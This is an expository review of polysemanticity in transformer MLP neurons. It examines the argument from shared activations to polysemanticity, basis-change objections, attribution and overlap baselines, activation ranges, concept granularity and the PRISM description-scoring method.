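# Polysemanticity in transformer MLP layers: what shared neurons show and how paraphrases test it

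## MLP neurons and the argument from shared neurons to polysemanticity

A unit in a neural network, such as a neuron, is polysemantic if it represents several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it represents one. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, give the example of a neuron that fires (outputs a high number) for both "lender" and "riverside". This observation alone does not show that the neuron is polysemantic, though many researchers would conclude that it represents both money and rivers. They may be right, but the neuron might, for instance, track the word "bank", which appears in text about both.

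The question matters because explaining or editing a model neuron by neuron requires knowing what each neuron does. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining neurons, warns that a single description of a neuron hides mixed meanings and predicts its behaviour less well.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

Current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called the embedding and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) gives the length of these lists as 768 for GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers have often studied since. The sum of the two lists is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector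 that the model keeps at each token position and updates as it runs. The stream passes through a stack of blocks (12 in GPT-2 small), each with an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer. Each layer computes a vector from the stream and adds it back in. The model then uses the final state of the stream to compute a probability for every possible next token.

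Attention layers move information between token positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that an MLP layer applies the same transformation to each position independently. It can respond to earlier words only through what attention has already added to the residual stream at the current position. For example, the vector that reaches a middle MLP layer at the token "bank" differs somewhat between a sentence about loans and one about fishing.

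Write x for the stream vector at one position, after a rescaling step that keeps its size in bounds. The MLP layer computes

h = act(W_in x + b)

and adds W_out h, plus a constant vector, to the stream. W_in is a matrix of learned weights, with 3,072 rows and 768 columns in GPT-2 small, and b holds one learned offset per row. The function act works on each number separately. In the original transformer it was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies each number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and so lets small negative values through.

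A neuron is one coordinate of h. Neuron j has the activation act(w_j · x + b_j), where w_j is row j of W_in, and the layer adds that activation times column j of W_out to the stream. If w_j · x is 3 and b_j is −1, the activation with ReLU is 2, and the layer adds twice the neuron's output column. If w_j · x is only 0.5, the activation is zero and the neuron contributes nothing at that position. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the input row, which determines which inputs activate a neuron, from the output column, which determines how the neuron affects the rest of the computation. Most of the evidence for polysemanticity concerns only the input row.

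GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. Larger models have far more. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which counts neurons the same way, lists 80 layers of 28,672 for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, or about 2.3 million in all. The Llama 3 models also compute h slightly differently. They pass one linear function of x through the nonlinearity and multiply the result by another linear function of x, so a neuron can take large negative values as well as large positive ones. Researchers still treat each coordinate of the hidden layer as a neuron.

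There is little reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, because one could rotate the stream's axes and adjust every weight matrix to match without changing the model's predictions, apart from details of the rescaling. The MLP's hidden layer does not allow this, because act operates on each coordinate separately, so rotating before act gives a different result from rotating after it. Barez and colleagues use the field's term for this, a privileged basis. It makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons but does not guarantee it.

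Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested how far the alignment goes by running 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2, trained from different random seeds, and searching for neurons that activate on the same inputs in every copy. As a baseline, they measured how well a neuron matches randomly rotated axes. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) exceeded the baseline correlation by more than 0.5. In GPT-2 small, about 4% did. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. The researchers concluded that the single neuron is probably the wrong unit for analyzing most of what the network does.

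### Where the observation came from

The best-known early case of polysemanticity comes from vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They could understand many of them, including curve detectors and a neuron that fires for dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. They also found neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

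Olah and colleagues concluded that some neurons respond to cats and cars as separate things, rather than to a shared feature that a human might overlook, such as an arrangement of round shapes. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites the neuron as much as possible. The resulting images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no intermediate form. They distinguished such neurons from the dog-head neuron, which responds to inputs that look different but all show dog heads. They also explained why neurons of the cat-and-car kind make a network's computation harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

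Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made an early systematic study of neurons in language models in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 10 neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, or 160 of its 65,536 neurons. For each neuron, they ran the model on every sentence in the training set, cut off after each word in turn, and kept the 25 fragments with the highest activation. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 fragments. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, often a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

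Geva and colleagues did not ask their annotators whether a neuron's patterns were unrelated, so the average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is not a count of distinct meanings. For example, one neuron in layer 6 has two clearly related labels, military subject matter and fragments that end in "base" or "bases". Only one annotator judged each neuron, so the average also depends on how finely each annotator divided the patterns. The study does show that neurons with a single, neat trigger are not typical.

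Clearer cases came three years later, when *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched the Pythia models, a family of open language models, for neurons that pick out compound words such as "social security" or "prime factors". Many neurons fired for a compound but not when either word was paired with a different one. In a much wider body of text, however, the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of other word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a run over ten billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations fell on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would have taken it for a German neuron. The 25 fragments per neuron that Geva and colleagues used could mislead in the same way.

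The same work describes a good candidate for a monosemantic neuron, one that fires on French text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues still would not commit to calling it monosemantic, because it also fires on French names in English text and because it is hard to rule out another rare trigger somewhere in billions of tokens.

More recent results are mixed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that neurons compare well with the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network built to be readable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) deals mainly with neurons that it can assume to be monosemantic, but it reports an exception in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active and no dedicated "red" neuron is. The paper calls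 this preliminary evidence, and it rests on one simple prompt. Polysemantic neurons therefore still occur in newer models, but how common they are remains in dispute.

### The argument in five premises

The inference from shared activation to polysemanticity has the same form whether the shared thing is a neuron or some other part of the model, so it helps to speak of a location L. Set out in full, it runs:

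1. Location L responds to concept A.
2. Location L responds to concept B.
3. A and B are distinct and unrelated.
4. L responds to the concepts, not to wording or format that the inputs share.
5. No single broader concept or general function explains both responses.

Therefore L is polysemantic.

In the running example, L is the neuron, A is lending and B is riversides. Published work tends to give numbers for the first two premises, treat the third as obvious and skip the last two, but any of the five can be false even when the others are true.

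In premises 1 and 2, "responds" should mean that a neuron activates strongly or, by some estimate, contributes substantially to the output. If any nonzero activation counted, unrelated sentences would share many neurons by chance. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. If two unrelated sentences each activated 30%, independently of each other, they would share about 9% of the layer, or some 370 neurons.

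Barez and colleagues use an even stricter definition, on which a neuron is polysemantic only if its activation is large for both concepts and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour in connection with both. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues require only that the neuron activate for multiple unrelated features. The difference is substantial, since a neuron can fire on riversides while its output column does not affect anything the model predicts about them. The five premises do not suffice for the stricter definition unless "responds" already includes the causal effect. They do suffice for the looser one, but then "serves" in the conclusion means little more than "fires for".

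Premise 3 seems safe for lending and riversides but less so for the neuron with the military bases, and there is no agreed measure of how unrelated two concepts must be. The definition by Barez and colleagues requires only two distinct concepts, although they discuss concepts that appear unrelated from a human perspective. Read literally, the definition would count a neuron used for both "loan" and "mortgage" as polysemantic.

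The word "bank" shows how the fourth premise can fail. If the evidence consists of one sentence about a bank that lends and one about the bank of a river, a neuron that detects the word will fire for both without representing either concept. Format can mislead in the same way. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues describe a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. If a comma precedes the key word in both sentences, this neuron will appear to be shared between lending and riversides. Researchers can check for such effects by rewording the inputs and keeping only the neurons that activate across the different wordings.

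Premise 5 covers the case in which L does respond to the content, but to only one thing in it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to stand for hockey players, alongside others for other sports. The others turned out to fire for their sport in general, but the hockey neuron appeared to be a Canada neuron. Anyone who had seen it fire for hockey players and for, say, Canadian place names could have wrongly declared it polysemantic. A general function, like a broader concept, can also explain why texts on unrelated subjects share a neuron. Some neurons in GPT-2 make the model's prediction of the next token more or less spread out, and such a neuron can be useful in text on any subject.

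This last premise is the hardest to establish because it says that no single concept unites the neuron's triggers. Olah and colleagues had unusually direct evidence for it in the case of the cat-and-car neuron, because they could use images optimized to activate that neuron. Most studies of text have to rely on a researcher's failure to think of a shared concept. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may use concepts for which people have no words. If so, two triggers that seem unrelated to every human reader could still belong to one concept in the model. Claims of monosemanticity face a similar difficulty, since the researcher has to rule out every additional concept.

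Even if all five premises hold, they do not establish that the model stores A and B in superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Many accounts take this further step. Superposition would explain why the neuron is shared, but none of the premises bears on how many features the model represents. Barez and colleagues likewise say in their survey that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause.

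## What counts as the same location

Premises 1 and 2 place two concepts at one location L, but how much follows depends on the size of L. Any two concepts share a layer, so a shared layer is no evidence of polysemanticity. A shared neuron is better evidence if the neuron is a real unit of the model and the overlap is greater than chance would produce.

### From layers to directions

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), 239,616 MLP neurons. Every token passes through all 26 MLP layers, so text about lending and text about riversides share every layer. A researcher could instead pick the single layer that matters most for each concept. Two concepts would then share a layer in 1 of 26 cases if all layers were equally likely, and probably more often in practice, since Geva and colleagues found topics mostly in the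 upper layers. Two neurons picked at random have a 1 in 239,616 chance of being the same. Unlike a shared layer, a shared neuron therefore needs an explanation, which may just be that the neuron fires on nearly everything.

A location can also be a set of neurons, which is larger than a single neuron but smaller than a layer. If lending activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 while riversides activate 1, 4 and 5, the two concepts share a neuron but not a set, and later layers can distinguish them by the other four neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) splits the MLP activations of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 into groups of neurons that fire together, and finds that specific combinations recur across related features. So when two concepts share a whole combination, it may well represent a broader concept that covers both (premise 5).

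A location can also be a range of a single neuron's activation values. For example, text about lending might produce activations between 1 and 3, and text about riversides might produce ones between 3.5 and 4.5.

A direction is a list of weights, one per neuron, and a concept's strength along it is the weighted sum of the activations. A single neuron is the direction with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on the rest. Two concepts can have different directions and still share a neuron. In a layer of three neurons, the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) are almost 70 degrees apart, but moving the same distance along either one raises the first neuron's activation by the same amount. Sparse autoencoders are one way to search for such directions.

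Defining locations more finely makes it more informative to find that two meanings share one, but less informative to find that they don't. With 3,072 neurons and a few hundred example sentences, some direction will separate almost any two groups of sentences, even groups drawn at random. A researcher who finds separate directions for lending and riversides has to test them on new sentences before concluding that the two meanings have different locations.

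### The change-of-basis objection

All of this assumes that a neuron is a real unit of the model and not just one coordinate in an arbitrary way of writing down a vector. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, illustrate the objection to this assumption with a three-dimensional network that represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If we multiply these vectors by a suitable matrix and adjust the next layer to compensate, "noun" becomes (0.5, −3, 2) and "singular" becomes (1.5, 7, 4). The network behaves exactly as before, but each coordinate now responds to all three concepts. If MLP layers allowed this, polysemantic neurons would be an artefact of the choice of coordinates.

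The argument is correct for a purely linear network. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, write such a network as W₂W₁x. If a matrix O rotates the first layer's output, changing the second layer's weights to W₂O⁻¹ keeps the function the same, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x.

In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity sits between the two matrices, so later weights can't always undo a rotation applied before it. For example, with two neurons, ReLU maps the inputs (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) to (0, 1) and (0, 0), so later layers can distinguish them. If both inputs are first rotated counterclockwise by 45 degrees, all their coordinates become negative. ReLU then maps both to (0, 0), and no later weights can recover the difference.

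Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of basis do pass through. They asked for which invertible matrices A there is a matrix B with

act(Az) = B act(z) for every z.

Without a nonlinearity, any invertible A is a permitted change of basis. With ReLU, A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. For GeLU, which GPT-2 uses, *Relative Representations* (2024) likewise allows only reordering and rescaling, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) rules out the rescaling. None of these operations mixes two neurons, so a neuron that responds to both lending and riversides will still respond to both after any change of basis that the nonlinearity permits.

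Godfrey and colleagues also transformed one layer of a trained image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when they reordered and rescaled the neurons than when they applied a random rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated and froze one layer after another, retraining the remaining layers each time. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights.

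Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found related evidence in a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for small sets of units that let the model choose correctly between verb forms such as "is" and "are" while every other unit of the same kind was held at its average. They needed about 100 times fewer MLP neurons than coordinates of the MLP's output, which has passed through W_out and no longer has a nonlinearity acting on each coordinate. They hypothesize that the nonlinearity explains the gap.

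It makes sense to ask what a neuron responds to, but the answer may not be a single concept. Brown and colleagues found that image models trained from different random seeds do not learn the same set of neurons, which is consistent with what Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found in GPT-2.

### Assigning a concept to a neuron

Researchers use three main kinds of evidence to link a neuron to a concept. They check whether its activation exceeds a threshold on text about the concept, they subtract its average activation on other text (the difference of means), or they compute an attribution score, an estimate of how much the neuron contributed to a given output. These can disagree completely. Consider three imaginary neurons, where the last column is the amount by which one unit of activation raises the model's score for "loan" as the next token:

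| Neuron | Average on lending text | Average on other text | Effect on "loan" per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

Neuron 1 has the highest activation, but it is just as active on other text. Neuron 2 has the largest difference of means, 1.4, but no effect on the prediction. A simple attribution score, which multiplies activation by effect, ranks neuron 3 first at 2.4, followed by neuron 1 at 2.0. If the score counts only activation above the level on other text, neuron 1 drops to zero. A threshold of 1 would miss neuron 3.

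Thresholds matter just as much in real models. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports a neuron in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small whose activation exceeds 0.1 on 70.9% of tokens but 1.0 on only 11.3%. At the lower threshold, this neuron would appear to serve most subjects people write about.

Attribution methods also differ in how many neurons they need. When Arora and colleagues compared two methods on the same task, one gave near-perfect results with only about 200 neurons, while the other needed more.

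Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested three ways of ranking units in a GPT-2 model that they had trained to classify texts by emotion. For each ranking, they set the top 30% of units to zero and measured how far accuracy fell on the target emotion. It fell by 73.5 percentage points when they ranked units by average absolute activation, by 52.4 when they used differences of means, and by only 5.2 when they used the weights of a trained classifier. Since each ranking selected the same number of units, the units themselves must have differed.

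The difference-of-means score adds up the differences over all pairs of emotions, so it produces one ranking of units for the whole dataset. Any two emotions therefore share all their top units by construction, and this overlap is not evidence about the model.

### Measures of overlap and their chance levels

Once each concept has a set of neurons, a common measure of how far two sets coincide is the Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each concept has a score for every neuron instead, one can use the cosine. This multiplies the two lists of scores entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors:

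cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Jaccard overlap ranges from 0 to 1 and cosine similarity from −1 to 1, but both are hard to interpret without knowing the value expected by chance.

Small sets of neurons overlap little by chance. Suppose two concepts are each assigned 20 neurons at random from the 3,072 in a GPT-2 small MLP layer. The expected number in common is 20 × 20 / 3,072, or about 0.13, and about 12% of such pairs would share at least one neuron. A researcher who compares a hundred pairs of concepts should therefore expect about a dozen to share a neuron, even if the sets have nothing to do with the concepts.

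Large sets overlap much more by chance. If two sets each independently cover a fraction p of the neurons, their intersection covers p² and their union 2p − p², so their expected Jaccard overlap is roughly p / (2 − p). For p = 0.3 this is 0.18. The same two sets, written as vectors of zeros and ones, have a cosine of 0.3, so Jaccard figures from one study are not comparable with cosines from another.

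Cosines between raw activations also have a high baseline, because activations after ReLU are never negative and so their products cannot cancel. If the inputs to the nonlinearity were independent standard normal numbers, two unrelated lists of activations in a wide layer would have a cosine of about 0.32 (1/π).

The Jaccard formula can also compare the sets of tokens on which two neurons fire. Two independent neurons that each fire on 95% of tokens have an overlap of 0.95 / 1.05, or about 0.90. Balogh gives this baseline for a group of five neurons that fire together in GPT-2 small, with pairwise overlaps between 0.91 and 0.998. The lowest is barely above the baseline. Even 0.998 is the expected overlap for two independent neurons that each fire on 99.9% of tokens, so each pair needs a baseline computed from its own firing rates.

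Random sets are often the wrong comparison for attribution scores too. Balogh scored the last layer's neurons on 20 factual prompts and kept the top 20 for each. On average, 7.3 of each top 20 belonged to one fixed group of 27 neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Most pairs of these facts would therefore share far more than the 0.13 neurons expected by chance, whatever the facts were about. Balogh points out that attribution favours influential neurons to begin with, so a fairer baseline would be higher. One such baseline is each concept's overlap with unrelated concepts under the same procedure.

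### Separate ranges within one neuron

Haider and colleagues then asked whether concepts that share a neuron might still be separable by how strongly they activate it. They used BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models fine-tuned on each classification task, and prompted Llama-3.2-3B with a few worked examples instead. The texts came from five labelled datasets, including film reviews (positive or negative), news (world, sports, business, science and technology) and encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. Each label counted as a concept. In the main experiments, they studied the penultimate layer and ranked its neurons by average absolute activation.

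In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%. This is well above chance, which would give 30% as a share of each set or 18% as a Jaccard overlap. Haider and colleagues take it to show a high degree of polysemanticity. But both classes are film reviews, so any neuron with large activations on all film reviews will rank high for both. Positive and negative are also opposite ends of one scale, so they are poor examples of unrelated concepts.

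Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, so the reply to the change-of-basis objection does not apply to them. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by an almost uniformly random rotation. In practice, though, the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each coordinate's updates separately. This is a weaker reason to study single coordinates than the reason for studying single MLP neurons.

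Within one such neuron, the activations for each class tended to form a bell curve around their own mean. Haider and colleagues describe these curves as overlapping to a limited extent in the most salient neurons and much more in the others. The overlap varies greatly by model. For BERT on the encyclopedia categories, 86% of pairwise comparisons had an overlap below 25%. For Llama on emotions, only 4% did, and 42% had an overlap above 75%. BERT's extra training had taught it to distinguish exactly these classes, and one would expect the effect to show in the penultimate layer.

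MLP neurons can also have separate activation ranges, but not with the same symmetrical shapes, because GeLU never outputs less than about −0.17. The GPT-2 neuron whose firing rate depends heavily on the threshold has one cluster of activations around 0.3 and another above 1.5.

Do two concepts in separate ranges share a location? They share the neuron's weights, and the layer adds the same output column to the stream for both, only in different amounts. If lending gives an activation of 2 and riversides give 4, whatever the column does for lending it does twice as strongly for riversides. A later layer can still pick out the lower range, but it needs a nonlinearity to do so. For example, with h as the activation,

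ReLU(h − 1) − 2 ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 3)

equals 1 at h = 2 and 0 at h = 4. The model would have to spend three later neurons on this. Without evidence that it does, the two concepts share a location as far as the rest of the computation is concerned.

Separate ranges may also belong to one graded concept. Haider and colleagues describe a Llama neuron whose mid-range activations go with business news, shifting gradually toward world news near the lower end and technology near the upper end. The neuron could be storing several topics in successive ranges or measuring one quantity that these topics have to different degrees. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how well a neuron's activations separate a set of concepts, and treats high scores as a sign of monosemanticity. A neuron with activations of 2 for lending and 4 for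 riversides would score as high as one with 2 for lending and 0 for riversides, even though only the first responds to both.

Haider and colleagues tested each class's range by setting a neuron's activation to zero only when it fell within 2.5 standard deviations of the neuron's mean. They compared this with setting the same neurons to zero on every input, using the top half of the neurons in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama. In GPT-2 on the encyclopedia categories, accuracy on the target class fell by 78 percentage points with ranges and 81 with whole neurons. Accuracy on the other classes fell by only 1.5 points with ranges, compared with 15 with whole neurons.

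Llama's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts that text, also rose less with ranges (from 7.0 to about 8) than with whole neurons (to about 12). Part of this advantage is built into the range method, which leaves activations outside the range unchanged. On the encyclopedia categories, Llama's accuracy on other classes still fell by 66 points with ranges, compared with 91 with whole neurons, so the ranges for most of these concepts were far from separate.

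## What counts as different concepts

Suppose a neuron responds to two things more often than chance would explain. Premise 3 then requires the two to be distinct, unrelated concepts, and premise 5 requires that no broader concept covers both. Measuring the neuron's activation is not enough to show whether either premise holds, because both depend on how people divide the subject matter of text into concepts.

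### Related concepts and broader ones

Toronto and hockey are distinct but related concepts. A neuron that fires on text about either may track Canada, like the supposed hockey neuron that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found. It should then also fire on a debate in the Canadian parliament but not on a hockey match in Helsinki. If it tracks hockey, and fires on Toronto only because the text mentions the city's team, it should fire on the match but not the debate. If it fires on both, neither Canada nor hockey explains all its responses.

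Premise 3 requires the concepts to be unrelated, while Barez and colleagues require only that they be distinct. The stricter requirement excludes pairs like Canada and hockey, which often come up together. A model could usefully represent both with one signal, so a shared neuron would be unsurprising. Lending and riversides rarely come up together, so a neuron that responds to both needs some other explanation.

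Toronto and hockey belong to the same subject, though they have no word in common. Lending and riversides are unrelated subjects that both involve the word "bank", so the neuron may be responding to the word (premise 4). Ait Hou and Hwa's experiment on word senses examines this possibility.

A single word can also involve several concepts at once. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the syllogism "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal." A neuron that fires on "Socrates" here may be responding to that name, names in general, the subject of a premise, a step in a logical argument or a capital letter. If the same neuron also fires on "Paris", a researcher might record philosophers and cities as two unrelated concepts when the neuron detects names.

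### Concepts that nobody has named

Names are an easy case because everyone has the concept. Some researchers object that many apparently polysemantic neurons represent a single concept that the observer has no word for. For example, a neuron might fire on physics text whenever the text describes a rise in the entropy of a gas. Entropy measures, roughly, how many arrangements of the molecules would look the same from outside. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see the neuron fire when a gas warms up and when two gases mix, and would conclude that it represents two unrelated concepts, heat and mixing.

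Olah and colleagues report that many neurons in their image classifier seemed mysterious at first but usually turned out to have a simple explanation. One family responds where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. This pattern has no everyday name, but detecting it helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

Nobody can refute the objection in its most general form, because any two triggers fall under some concept if we are free to invent one. We could define "lendriver" as anything to do with loans or riversides, and the neuron would then have a single concept. But this only renames the list of known triggers. A genuine broader concept should also tell us something new about when the neuron fires. Entropy does:

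| Event in the text | Fires if it tracks heat or mixing | Fires if it tracks rising entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gas warms up in a sealed tank | Yes | Yes |
| Two gases at the same temperature mix | Yes | Yes |
| A gas expands into an empty chamber | No | Yes |
| A piston slowly compresses an insulated gas | Yes | No |

When an ideal gas expands into a vacuum, its entropy rises, although it doesn't warm up or mix with anything. Slow compression without friction or heat loss warms the gas but leaves its entropy unchanged. If a neuron fired on the expansion but not on the compression, that would be strong evidence that it responds to entropy, even to a researcher who had started with two separate labels.

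The same method can answer the objection in a particular case. The researcher proposes broader concepts and, for each one, writes texts on which the concept and the list of triggers predict different activations. If the neuron's activations match the list every time, the single-idea explanation becomes less plausible, although someone can always propose another candidate. Searching for triggers without a candidate in mind also helps. Olah and colleagues did this when they optimized images to activate the cat-and-car neuron, and they found no intermediate form.

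### Granularity and the mapping from concepts to neurons

Some people divide concepts more finely than others. Swedish has different words for a mother's brother (*morbror*) and a father's brother (*farbror*), while English calls both "uncle". A neuron that fires for both would seem to have one trigger to an English speaker and two to a Swedish speaker.

Zhang and Wang include this dependence in their definition of monosemanticity. They start with a set C of concepts to explain and a set U of units, such as neurons or the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The map from C to U must be injective, meaning that distinct concepts map to distinct units, because someone who sees a shared unit become active cannot tell which concept is responsible.

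The condition applies to a set of concepts, C, "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity". If C contains only finance and landscape, a neuron that fires for both "loan" and "mortgage" counts as monosemantic, because both words fall under finance. If C lists loans and mortgages separately, the same neuron does not count as monosemantic. The claim "this neuron is monosemantic" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies C.

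If concepts are divided finely enough, a layer cannot give each one its own neuron. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so 3,073 concepts are too many, whatever the model has learned. This limit does not settle Premise 3, which is about unrelated concepts, because a model might in principle share neurons only among related ones.

An injective function is also an awkward model for neurons, because a function assigns each concept exactly one unit and a concept usually involves many neurons. It is more accurate to speak of a relation, meaning a set of pairs that each match a concept with a neuron. Write N(a) for all the neurons paired with concept a. "Distinct concepts have distinct units" could then mean either of two things:

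N(a) ≠ N(b), or N(a) ∩ N(b) = ∅.

The inequality requires only that the two sets differ, so they can still share some neurons. An empty intersection requires that they share none, which is what people normally mean when they call every neuron in a layer monosemantic. Two researchers using these different conditions could agree on which neurons respond to what and still disagree about whether the concepts have distinct units. The empty intersection is very demanding, since a layer of 3,072 neurons has room for at most 153 such concepts if each needs 20 neurons.

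Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts or of the units that correspond to each. Researchers can check the condition directly on artificial data, where they choose the concepts. For real models, Zhang and Wang use indirect evidence. A large language model (LLM) describes a unit from texts that activate it strongly. Another LLM then uses the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they activate the unit. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

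They tested more than 600 SAEs this way. The judge ranked all three texts correctly about 62% of the time for the quarter of units that contribute most to total activation, and about 64% of the time for the rest. The gap is small, but it goes against the hope that the most heavily used units would be the cleanest. The errors do not prove that units are polysemantic. A unit may respond to a second concept that the description misses, but the description may also be poor, or the unit may respond to a single idea that neither LLM can put into words.

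### PRISM: scoring how far a neuron's triggers differ

Instead of asking whether one description suffices, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each neuron several descriptions and measure how much they differ. Their method, PRISM, has four steps:

1. Run the model on English web texts, each cut or padded to 512 tokens, and average the neuron's activation over each text. Keep 1,000 texts spread across the top 1% of these averages.
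2. Convert each text into a vector with a separate embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of five centres and then moves the centres to the middle of their clusters.
3. For each cluster, show an LLM (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) the 20 texts with the highest averages, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they share.
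4. Convert the five descriptions into vectors and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs.

A high score means that the descriptions are close in meaning, which Kopf and colleagues take as a sign of monosemanticity. A low score makes the neuron look polysemantic. The score gives premise 3 the graded measure of relatedness it otherwise lacks, but it doesn't set a threshold below which two concepts count as unrelated.

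Sampling across the top 1% partly protects against cases like the neuron whose strongest activations nearly all fell on the same German fragment. But averaging over 512 tokens can easily miss a neuron that activates strongly on one rare word, because an activation of 5 on a single token raises the average by only 0.01.

Kopf and colleagues applied PRISM to 60 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and 60 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and to SAE units in two other models. To check a description, they had an LLM write ten texts that fit it. They then measured how often such a text activated the neuron more than a random text did, which would be about 50% of the time for a useless description.

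In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 85% on average, compared with 64% for an earlier method that writes only one. But choosing the best of five raises the score by itself. When Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five descriptions borrowed from other neurons, the best of those still scored 65%. This 65% is the fairer baseline, and the neurons' own descriptions beat it by 20 points, so they contain real information about the neurons.

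The results for Llama are harder to interpret because the descriptions barely predicted when a neuron fires, with the average description scoring only 52%, just above chance. The five descriptions of a neuron were often nearly as dissimilar as descriptions picked at random from different neurons. This could mean the neurons are extremely polysemantic, but the descriptions may also differ simply because most of them are wrong. A low PRISM score is good evidence of polysemanticity only when the individual descriptions also predict when the neuron fires.

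Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL meets this condition. OpenAI had listed it as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM produced several different descriptions, three of which scored 98% or 99%. Those three concern numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns. One trigger might still explain all three. The texts in the "a" and "an" cluster had the highest average activation (0.75, against 0.46 and 0.42), and these words are also common in expressions such as "a year" and in personal stories. Testing the neuron on personal stories without "a" or "an" would help show whether it responds to the stories themselves or only to those words.

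This example suggests that the embedding model may cluster texts by similarities that don't affect the neuron's activation. If a neuron responds to a small grammatical word, the texts that activate it may fall into five clusters by subject, and the LLM may then describe the subjects instead of the word.

PRISM also always makes five clusters, so even a perfectly monosemantic neuron gets five descriptions. Kopf and colleagues tried other numbers on GPT-2 XL:

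| Clusters per neuron | Best description | Average description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 82% | 69% |
| 5 | 85% | 65% |
| 10 | 88% | 61% |

With more clusters, the best description becomes more accurate, but the average one gets worse because the method splits coherent patterns. This is the granularity problem again, since the researcher chooses how many concepts to look for before examining the neuron.

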